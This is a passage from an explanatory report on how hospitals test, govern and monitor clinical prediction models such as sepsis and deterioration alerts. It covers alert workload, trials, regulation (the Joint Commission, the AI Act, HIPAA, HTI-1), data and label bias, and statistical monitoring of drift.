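The table shows the workload if 40 patients deteriorate each month, each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes, and Epic's Deterioration Index performs as it did in the seven-hospital study, with a PPV of 6% at a threshold of 41 and 14% at 54.

| Threshold | Deteriorating patients found | Alerts per month | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
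| 41 | 20 | 333 | 83 hours |
| 54 | 10 | 71 | 18 hours |

The lower threshold identifies ten more patients but adds about 65 hours of work, or 6.5 hours for each additional patient. Some hospitals would consider that well worth the time. But if the nurses have only 40 hours a month to spare, they will leave more than half of the alerts at the lower threshold unanswered, largely at random.

Duke's health system calculates the workload a model would create before running it, even in silent mode, where clinicians don't see its output. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, its teams measure the number of alerts per shift, the time it takes to evaluate each alert, and the consequences of each false positive and false negative. A count per shift is more useful than a monthly total because alerts cluster and fewer people work at night.

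Van Calster and colleagues want medical consequences to determine the threshold, but a hospital can also take staff time into account. The consequences of a false alert and a missed case set the lowest threshold worth using, and limited staff time may force the hospital to use a higher one. If the gap between the two thresholds is wide, the hospital should probably hire more staff or do without the model.

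A hospital also needs to check the chosen threshold on later patients. Kwong and colleagues set their threshold to reach 90% sensitivity in their validation data. In the final silent run, the image-only model reached 99% sensitivity but only 52% specificity, so it flagged nearly half of the kidneys without a blockage.

### Checking subgroups

A model with good overall results may still perform poorly for patients of one sex, age or ethnic group. Kwong and colleagues compared results by sex, affected side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found sensitivity above 90% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys. They concluded that this supported the model's overall safety.

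That conclusion rests on small numbers. Only six of the obstructed kidneys in the final silent run belonged to girls. The model found all six, and the paper reports a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but an exact 95% interval for six out of six is 54% to 100%. A hospital that cannot pool its data with others should record such a group as untested rather than safe.

### Planning the response and running a pilot

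Before the model sends live alerts, the hospital has to decide who will receive them, what that person should do and how soon, and who takes over if nobody responds. It also needs to ask doctors whether they would take the recommended action.

A trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital shows why models need testing in the hospital before use. Its model used 11 factors to calculate every patient's risk of a blood clot each day. VUMC News' *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) reports that researchers developed the model from more than 110,000 admissions. A specialist team used the scores to pick out the children at highest risk, but over 15 months the trial found no significant reduction in clots. The children's own doctors followed only about a quarter of the recommendations to start a blood thinner, perhaps because these drugs can cause bleeding, and better predictions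 would have done little to make them follow more.

In a pilot, a few wards use the live alerts, and the hospital can see for the first time whether nurses open them, whether doctors order unnecessary tests, and whether anyone stops checking on patients who have no alert.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers studies at this stage. Researchers should describe the users and their training, the version of the system, and how it fitted into care. They should report how often users followed its recommendations, any changes to the system during the study, and all significant errors and harms. They should also evaluate how easy the system is to use. The guideline is for published studies, but a hospital that doesn't intend to publish could also use it to plan its pilot.

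### Why accuracy does not establish benefit

An alert helps a patient only if it is correct, it tells staff something new, they act on it, and acting earlier improves the outcome. The hospital in the earlier example had 500 cases of sepsis and 400 correct alerts. If staff are already treating 60% of the flagged patients, 160 alerts tell them something new. If staff act promptly on half of those, 80 patients get earlier treatment. If earlier treatment saves one patient in 20, the model saves four lives.

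Under these assumptions, perfect sensitivity would raise the total to five, but responding promptly to every alert would raise it to eight. The hospital must also weigh any benefit against the harm from the 950 false alerts.

To learn whether a model helps, a hospital must compare patients whose clinicians see the alerts with similar patients whose clinicians do not. Such comparisons are rare. A Toronto team found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

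CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the general reporting guideline for randomized trials with 14 items specific to AI. Authors should name the type of model in the title or abstract and give its version. They should explain how they selected the input data and handled poor or missing data, what expertise users needed, and how the output contributed to decisions. They should also analyze the model's errors and say whether others can access the model. These details can help readers of a disappointing trial tell whether the model, the data or the users' response to the output was at fault.

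### What randomized trials found

The CONCERN early warning system produced one of the largest benefits so far. It scores patients every hour, using signs in the nursing record that nurses are worried, such as more frequent checks. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti and colleagues (2024) randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, so that staff on only some units saw the scores. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the scores and 0.95% without them, or one death fewer for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and stays were 11.2% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, possibly because staff acted sooner.

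Researchers criticized Epic's first sepsis model because its score partly reflected what doctors already suspected. CONCERN's score reflects clinicians' suspicions by design. It would probably do badly in a test that counted only scores recorded before anyone was worried, yet patients did better with it, presumably because one nurse's concern now reached the whole team. An alert that reflects a clinician's suspicions may therefore be useful to colleagues, even if it is redundant for that clinician.

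A trial at the University of Virginia tested a model that turned continuous heart-monitor data into a visual display of each patient's risk of an imminent emergency. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) set out the design in advance in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*. The trial randomly assigned beds to have the display or not, and staff learned how to read it. Among patients who had an emergency, those with the display had more hours free of such events, but the difference was not statistically significant.

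The trial may have missed a real effect. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, which removed those patients from the analysis, and they tended to move sicker patients into beds with the display. Randomizing whole units, as in CONCERN, makes such moves harder. It is also possible that a display without a prescribed response does not change care much.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients. A model used electrocardiograms to estimate patients' risk of death and sent doctors warnings about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group.

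Few hospitals could run such a trial alone. A trial that randomizes individual patients needs roughly 7,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality as large as CONCERN's, and one that randomizes whole units needs more. Most hospitals can only measure earlier steps, such as the time to antibiotics, or compare mortality before and after launch.

Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals, where Epic's Deterioration Index alerted rapid response teams. Mortality dropped from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the reduction in odds was 18%, so a change in the patients explains part of the drop. Other improvements in care may explain more of it.

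For hospitals that cannot randomize, *DEPLOYR* suggests a better design, comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but only the first triggers alerts, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the alerts. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the hospital needs many of them.

### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask of hospitals

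In the United States, the closest thing to a common standard for local testing comes from two private organizations: the Joint Commission, which is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). When the Joint Commission announced their partnership, it said the work would reach over 80% of the country's healthcare organizations and programs (Joint Commission, 2025).

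The Joint Commission and CHAI published their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, in September 2025. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor before buying a tool how it tested the tool, how it evaluated bias and for which populations, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents local patients. The hospital should then check for bias itself or with the vendor's help, before and after launch.

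The guidance sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, and much of it applies only "when possible" or "as appropriate". CHAI's own sequence is more specific, with a silent evaluation and then a small pilot before wider use. In May 2026, CHAI published playbooks with controls and templates in eight areas, including vendor contracts and managing a model from purchase to retirement (CHAI, 2026).

A few days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the same work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, any healthcare organization can apply, but the program does not validate individual tools. A certificate therefore means that a hospital has a process for testing models, but a particular model may still perform badly there. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first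 to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first certified system in August.

The guidance would have much more influence if it became part of ordinary accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. It was not part of accreditation when Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) assessed it in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. They expect many hospitals to find it "aspirational", and question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. They argue that state agencies license doctors, so hospitals do not examine every doctor's competence from scratch. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms, but the Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that a coalition with many industry members would entrench the dominant vendors.

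Central testing could replace part of the local work. A laboratory with data from many hospitals could measure accuracy in small subgroups far better than one hospital can. But it would not have found Toronto's png files, and it could not account for how many nurses each hospital has on duty at night.

In England, a standard called DCB0160 requires NHS organizations to assess the clinical hazards of health software and write a safety case before using it. The standard covers hazards in general, so a hospital can comply without measuring a model's accuracy on its own patients.

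### How a governance committee works

Many hospitals have a committee decide whether the test results are good enough. Under the joint guidance, its members may include executives, clinicians, and specialists in information technology, safety, privacy and compliance, along with staff and patient representatives. The hospital can use an existing committee, but one person with technical expertise should lead the work, and the hospital's board should get regular reports.

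A department that wants a model typically starts by submitting an intake form. The committee adds the model to an inventory, rates its risk and decides which tests it needs. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds. A committee might require, for example, at least 60% sensitivity and no more than five false alerts per true one over three months of silent running. Setting these thresholds before anyone sees the results makes it harder for enthusiasts to explain away a bad result. The committee also needs a route for reporting problems after launch and the authority to switch a model off.

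Risk can be hard to rate, as CHAI's risk tool shows. The tool rates a sepsis alert as high-risk for closeness to the patient, and for data transparency if the vendor shares nothing about its training data. But it rates the alert as low-risk for human involvement if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts. This low rating is too generous, because clinicians catch only some wrong outputs and have nothing to review when the model misses a patient. A committee should see evidence that the review works before it lowers a rating.

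Little research shows whether committees make care safer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many papers on the need for ownership and reporting structures, but limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models.

### How many hospitals test their models

Two sets of survey figures seem to disagree about how many US hospitals evaluate their predictive models. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that about 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used such models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. A year later the shares were apparently 82% and 74%, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*.

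Both teams used the American Hospital Association's survey, which asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated. The answers ranged from all to none.

| Share of hospitals with predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
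| Evaluated or monitored all or most after launch | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's figures are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so that is probably what they measure. The 82% and 74% also include hospitals that tested only some or a few. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose by 8 percentage points in a year, and the share that tested them for bias rose by 13. These increases are smaller than those suggested by comparing Nong's figures with the 82% and 74%.

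In 2024, respondents at 15% of hospitals did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and respondents at 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. Very few said that their hospital had tested none of its models. The respondent was usually the chief information officer, who might be expected to know, but 74% of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluation. Two-thirds of hospitals had a committee specifically for predictive models.

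Even the stricter figures probably overstate how often hospitals test models before use. Hospitals reported on their own testing, only about half of those invited in 2024 responded, and some of the models were for billing and scheduling. The survey had no questions about whether the test came before launch, whether it included a silent run, or what the hospital did about a bad result.

Newer figures cover adoption and governance more than testing. By 2026, three-quarters of US health systems had deployed at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier, according to *Clinical Domain*. Fewer than 30% had a formal AI governance framework, according to CHAI's July 2026 presentation. That is compatible with two-thirds of hospitals having a committee in 2024, because a hospital can have a committee for predictive models without a formal framework for all AI, and the 2024 figure excludes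 hospitals without predictive models.

Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were more likely than independent ones to have tested their models, and the gap in accuracy testing widened between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 66% of system hospitals and 44% of independent ones had tested all or most of their models for accuracy. In 2024, the figures were 76% and 41%. For bias, the 2024 figures were 62% and 31%.

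Money and expertise explain much of the difference in testing between hospitals. Nong points out that well-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy products off the shelf. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and these hospitals may be unable to carry out a bias audit.

The survey's wording may explain part of the gap, because it counted tests on data from the "hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large chain could answer yes because of a test at the chain's main campus. This may be why for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, reported the highest rates, 83% for both accuracy and bias. A shared test is better than none, but patients at a rural branch may differ a good deal from those at the main campus.

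## Rules for the data behind a model

Tests of a model compare its output with hospital records. If the records misrepresent patients, the model can reproduce the error and still pass the tests. Regulators therefore also set rules for the data. Medical device and anti-discrimination laws push developers to collect data on every kind of patient, while privacy law limits what they may collect.

### How data can spoil a model that looks accurate

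The data may come from the wrong mix of patients. Suppose 90% of the septic patients in a test belong to one group, in which the model finds 80% of cases, and 10% belong to another, in which it finds 50%. Overall sensitivity is 77%, but a hospital that mostly treats the second group would miss almost half its cases. *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) found that 40 of 56 studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that 34 states contributed no patients. Adding more patients from the same hospitals would make the results more precise without making them more representative.

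Hospitals may also record the same input differently. Differences in units and file formats are easy to convert, but differences in care are harder to spot. If a hospital measures lactate in every emergency patient, a missing result usually means a delay or a lost sample. If it measures lactate only when a doctor suspects sepsis, a missing result suggests that the patient looked well. A model trained at the second hospital will learn to associate missing results with lower risk, which will be wrong at the first.

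*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) reports that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the time when staff ordered the test predicted survival better than the result did.

Some errors in the data come from the measuring device. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared fingertip oxygen readings with blood samples. In one group of hospital patients, among those whose fingertip readings looked acceptable, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had dangerously low oxygen. A model that relies on these readings will tend to underestimate how ill Black patients are, and cleaning the records cannot recover the true values.

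A bad label is the hardest fault to detect, because testers judge the model against the same label. Sepsis labels, for example, usually miss patients whose infection nobody suspected. If doctors suspect sepsis less often in one group, the model will learn that the group is at low risk, and a test that uses the same label won't reveal the error.

### A label that measured cost instead of need

The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm at an academic hospital, using records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The programs were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each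 patient's medical costs over the coming year. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance claims and generally rise with illness.

The model did not use race as an input, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, Black patients got lower scores than equally ill White patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

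External validation would probably not have caught this bias. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have looked accurate in a test at another hospital that used cost as the outcome. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a different measure, the number of active chronic conditions. They could make that comparison only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

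They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 27% when it predicted chronic conditions. The developer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured people and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758. This label still probably understates need, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

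Soon after publication, New York's health and insurance regulators told the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it was not discriminatory. In August 2022, California's attorney general asked hospitals how they dealt with bias in such tools. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment and knew little about how the vendor built its models, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias. Removing race would have made no difference to the care-management algorithm, which never used it.

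The California Department of Justice also describes a model in San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those patients' slots. The clinics double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often. The predictions may well have been correct, since people without a car or paid leave do miss more appointments. In that case, a better label would not have helped, and the clinics would have needed a different response, such as offering transport.

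### What Article 10 of the AI Act demands

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which is due to apply to medical devices from August 2028, sets requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. They fall on the developer. Applied to a sepsis model, they raise questions such as these:

| Article 10 requires the developer to | Question for a sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Record where the data came from and their original purpose | Did staff enter the diagnosis codes for care or for billing? |
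| State what the data are supposed to measure | Does an antibiotic order show sepsis, or only a doctor's suspicion? |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Are there enough patients over 80? |
| Take account of the setting where people will use the system | Do the buyers' hospitals order lactate tests in the same way? |
| Examine the data for bias that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and reduce it | Do doctors miss sepsis more often in some groups? |
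| Identify gaps in the data | For which groups are there too few cases to test? |

The second row addresses the fault in the care-management algorithm. The developer would have had to write down the assumption that cost represents need, and an assessor could then have challenged it. The assessor might not have done so, since the assumption seemed reasonable to many health systems for years.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and it requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". Some flexibility is unavoidable, because no hospital dataset is free of errors. But until technical standards fill in the detail, two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same dataset. Hospitals will get the instructions for use rather than the full file. These instructions must include relevant information about the data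 and, where appropriate, results for particular groups.

The Act also uses "validation" differently from medicine. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that "validation data" means data for tuning a model during development. A developer's claim that it meets the Act's rules on validation data is therefore not evidence of external validation. What clinicians call validation is closer to the Act's "testing", an "independent evaluation" before sale, but even this does not require an outside tester.

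### Reusing patients' records

Developers need the records of real patients, who gave the information in order to get treated. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. Treatment is one exception, but building a model for future patients usually falls outside it. The developer then needs explicit consent, or a law that permits the work for purposes such as scientific research or the safety of care and devices. National laws set much of the detail of these conditions, so a developer that combines records from five member states may have to satisfy five different sets.

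Consent is difficult to obtain for hundreds of thousands of old records. Patients who reply to a consent request tend to differ from those who do not, so a dataset based on consent may be less representative than one drawn from all of the hospital's patients.

Testing needs a legal basis too. In 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law when it gave the company DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test an alert for kidney injury. Although this was a safety test of a useful tool, the Commissioner held that the trust should have told patients enough to expect their records to be used this way.

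The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, should make access to health data easier. From March 2029, hospitals and other data holders will have to make many types of records available for listed purposes, including training and testing algorithms in medical devices. A developer or researcher will apply to a national body for a permit, work on the data in a secure computing environment, and take out only anonymous results. This could help independent validation a good deal, because outside researchers could test a model on patients from several countries without negotiating with each hospital. Patients will be able to opt out, and if some groups do so more than others, the data will become less representative.

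In the United States, HIPAA's privacy rules let a hospital use its own records without patients' permission for "health care operations", including quality assessment. This normally covers local validation of a model the hospital has bought. A study designed to produce general knowledge counts as research and needs either each patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board.

A company that wants records for its own product often gets de-identified data, which HIPAA does not protect. To de-identify records, a hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The 18 include all dates more specific than a year, which makes it hard to study how a model's accuracy changes from month to month. For research, a hospital can instead share a "limited data set" that keeps dates, under an agreement restricting its use. Race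 is not among the 18 identifiers, so it can stay in the data.

### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

US law has no general equivalent of Article 10. FDA recommends that developers of decision support describe their data. For tools outside device law, the closest thing to a binding rule was HTI-1, ONC's certification rule for record systems. Its 31 source attributes covered a model's origins and performance, how the developer had tried to make the model fair, and when it would next be updated. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be told whether a tool used particular demographic data. According to The Regulatory Review, developers also had to manage risks to a model's validity, reliability, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.

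The rule set no minimum for accuracy or fairness. It applied to models that a certified record company supplied, even if another company had built them, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. It generally did not cover tools that hospitals bought separately or built themselves, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*. One hospital could therefore receive a full disclosure about its sepsis model while another hospital with a similar model received none.

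In December 2025, ONC proposed the HTI-5 rule, which would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise another to drop the entire "model card" requirement. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC cut only 14 criteria after public comments. It still removed the model card requirement, although a large majority of the public comments opposed this, according to Nonalgorithmic. That requirement and the duty to manage risks both end in December.

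The California Department of Justice summarizes and disputes the four reasons ONC gave in its proposal. The first was that clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening one. California replied that hospitals had told its investigators they needed this information, and it cited a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Neither reply shows that anyone read the cards, since people can value transparency without reading them. But ONC made its argument less than a year after the duty began, when few hospitals could have published anything about their use of the cards.

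ONC's second reason, that the expected benefits had not appeared, has the same weakness. The third was that the duty applied to health-record companies but not to other technology companies selling to hospitals. This is the strongest of the four reasons, because a health-record company had to document a rival's model that it offered to customers, while the rival could sell the same model directly without a card. Extending the duty to every company would also have removed the inconsistency, but ONC's certification program covers only companies that seek its certificate.

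The last reason was that less paperwork would promote innovation. ONC estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion, but Pennic says this figure covers all the removed and revised criteria, so it doesn't measure the cost of the model cards alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system developers, welcomed the final rule without mentioning the cards.

Supporters of the cards argued for improving them. The Regulatory Review proposed a machine-readable version with a record of changes, so that hospital committees could check each update automatically. That would have addressed the complaint about busy clinicians better than repeal does, although developers would have had to pay for it.

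Some disclosure will continue. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to keep supplying documentation voluntarily. Epic opposed the draft of HTI-1, according to *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon* (Becker's Hospital Review), but it has already built the cards, and large customers can ask for them. Small hospitals that buy from small developers are in a weaker position to get such documentation.

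### A hospital's duty not to discriminate

The one remaining federal duty falls on hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which include nearly every US hospital. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

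Checking a tool's inputs is a poor way to find label bias. It would have flagged the care-management algorithm only because the algorithm used age and sex, and a hospital might then have checked those two inputs and stopped. The general ban on discrimination applies to every tool, but a hospital would look for a problem only if it already suspected one.

ONC defended the end of the model cards partly by pointing to this rule, which requires hospitals to find out which demographic inputs a model uses. But the cards had given hospitals that information. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule, it said it would consider what information a hospital had received from the developer when judging whether the hospital's efforts were reasonable. A hospital that receives less information may therefore have to do less to comply.

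The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule, largely in response to complaints, but patients whom a model never flagged will rarely know they have reason to complain. An executive order of April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another, as the care-management algorithm did. The rule remains in force, but federal action against a similar algorithm now seems unlikely, and no widely reported case has tested what "reasonable efforts" means. State attorneys general can still act under their own laws.

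### How much developers disclose

Earlier audits suggest that hospitals can expect voluntary disclosure to be incomplete. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 models with 15 sets of reporting guidelines. For the median model, the documents covered 39% of the applicable items. This is a harsh measure, because research guidelines include more than most buyers need. But these documents were for customers, and the public saw less.

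Regulatory review does not necessarily lead to better public information about a device. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers FDA's summaries for 692 AI devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of test patients, and about 18% reported their age. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scores the public documents of 14 radiology products certified in Europe. The median score was 29%, with large gaps on training data. Neither study includes information that regulators saw only in confidential files.

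Disclosures must also be true. The California Department of Justice cites a settlement between Texas and a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products. Specific written claims in a model card are easier to test than a sales pitch, though a model card alone would not have prevented the alleged conduct.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project, for documenting and using health datasets. Those who assemble a dataset should explain why it exists, who is missing from it and why, and whether patients reported their own ethnicity or staff assigned it. They should also describe known errors that affect some groups more than others. Developers who use the dataset should name in advance the groups at risk of worse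 results, test the model on each group, and report what they could not test.

These recommendations cover how staff collected the data, which a model card may leave out. For example, a card may report that 12% of the training patients were Black, while the dataset's documentation might show that staff guessed the race of a third of them, which makes comparisons between groups less reliable. The recommendations are voluntary, and a developer who buys an old dataset may find that nobody remembers how staff collected it.

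### Privacy and tests for fairness

A developer cannot compare a model's results between ethnic groups without knowing which patients belong to each. The GDPR gives ethnicity, but not age or sex, the same special protection as health data. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore makes an exception that lets the developer of a high-risk system process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. The developer must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

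Permission to use data does not help if nobody has collected it. French hospitals, for example, generally do not record ethnicity, so researchers there could not repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis. Restrictions on collecting this data are reasonable, given how European governments have used ethnic records in the past. But they also mean that a hospital can honestly report no evidence of ethnic bias because it has no way to look for it.

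American records usually include race, but small groups are a problem there too. To measure sensitivity with reasonable precision at 5% sepsis prevalence, a hospital needs about 4,900 patients from each group. For a group that makes up 3% of admissions, that requires about 163,000 admissions in total. Many hospitals would merge small groups into "other", which can hide a serious failure in one of them. Publishing results for a very small group can also reveal who its members are.

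Pooling records from many hospitals would provide enough cases, but it would mean sharing the most sensitive data more widely. For testing, it is better for each hospital to run the same model on its own patients and share only the counts, such as 40 cases found out of 50 in a given group. A coordinator can add up the counts and withhold any that are too small to publish safely. The hospitals would still have to agree on how to define sepsis and record ethnicity, or the totals would combine counts of different things.

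## Monitoring a model in use

A model that passes every test before launch can become less accurate, because its weights stay fixed while the hospital changes. Hospitals usually find this drift only if they keep measuring the model's accuracy.

### What changes after launch

A hospital's patients may change, as they did when COVID-19 arrived and alerts from Epic's first sepsis model jumped. Its diagnostic coding may also change. If the hospital starts to record sepsis more readily, its recorded cases rise, and the model seems to miss more of them even though the patients are the same.

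A new laboratory analyzer that reads lactate slightly high will raise many patients' scores, and data faults like this can last a long time. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports an interview with a computer scientist who described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. The hospital found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

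Better treatment lowers the real risk below what the model predicts, as happened with heart surgery and EuroSCORE. The model may also change if a vendor releases a new version or a hospital refits it to recent patients, and a threshold chosen for the old version may then produce far more alerts.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used records from a network of hospitals to measure drift in a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they kept the model fixed, their monitoring procedure raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic because the predicted risks no longer matched patients' outcomes. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

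Other measured changes are smaller. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a model for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. Some of that variation may be chance, and some drift is routine. One specialist Owens and colleagues interviewed said his team's predictions always drift and differ even between Mondays and Fridays. A hospital therefore needs to know the normal variation before it can recognize a fault.

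### What to track

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking most of the measures below. They become available at very different speeds.

| Measure | When the hospital can know it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: averages, units, missing values | Same day | A broken data feed or a new analyzer |
| Number of alerts | Same day | Scores that have moved up or down, for any reason |
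| Clinicians' responses | Within days | Alerts that staff ignore or follow without checking |
| PPV | Once outcomes are known | A larger share of false alerts |
| Calibration | Once outcomes are known | Predicted risks that are too high or too low |
| Subgroup results | After months | A decline that affects one group of patients |
| Deaths, length of stay | After months or years | No benefit, or harm |

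The quick measures are indirect. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters to patients, while direct monitoring needs outcome data that may be hard to get. For example, if a new drug halves the risk of an event, the inputs and the number of alerts may look normal while every predicted risk is double the true risk.

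Counting correct and false alerts also does not reveal missed cases. For software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. The same kind of audit is slow for a sepsis model. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, 100 of the 8,650 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a random sample of 300 of their charts would contain only three or four missed cases. Reading those charts at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Reviewing patients who went to intensive care without an alert would find more missed cases per hour, but only severe ones.

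### How long a decline takes to detect

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its PPV has fallen from 20% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many alerts in each of the two periods it compares:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.85]}{(0.20 - 0.15)^2} \approx 900$$

A hospital with 100 alerts a month needs nine months of data from before the fall and nine months from after it. San Diego, with about 235 alerts a month, would need almost four months from each period. A larger fall, such as from 20% to 10%, is much easier to detect. It takes about 200 alerts from each period, or two months of data from each at the smaller hospital.

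A control chart can shorten the wait because it updates after every alert. Feng and colleagues use a type called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. In a simple version, the total starts at zero and never goes below it. Each false alert adds 0.06, and each correct alert subtracts 0.29. These numbers are logarithms of how much more or less likely each result is at a PPV of 15% than at 20%. The total tends to stay low while the PPV is 20% and to climb once it falls to 15%. If the hospital sets the alarm at 4, the chart will detect the fall after about four months on average and give a false alarm about once in five years.

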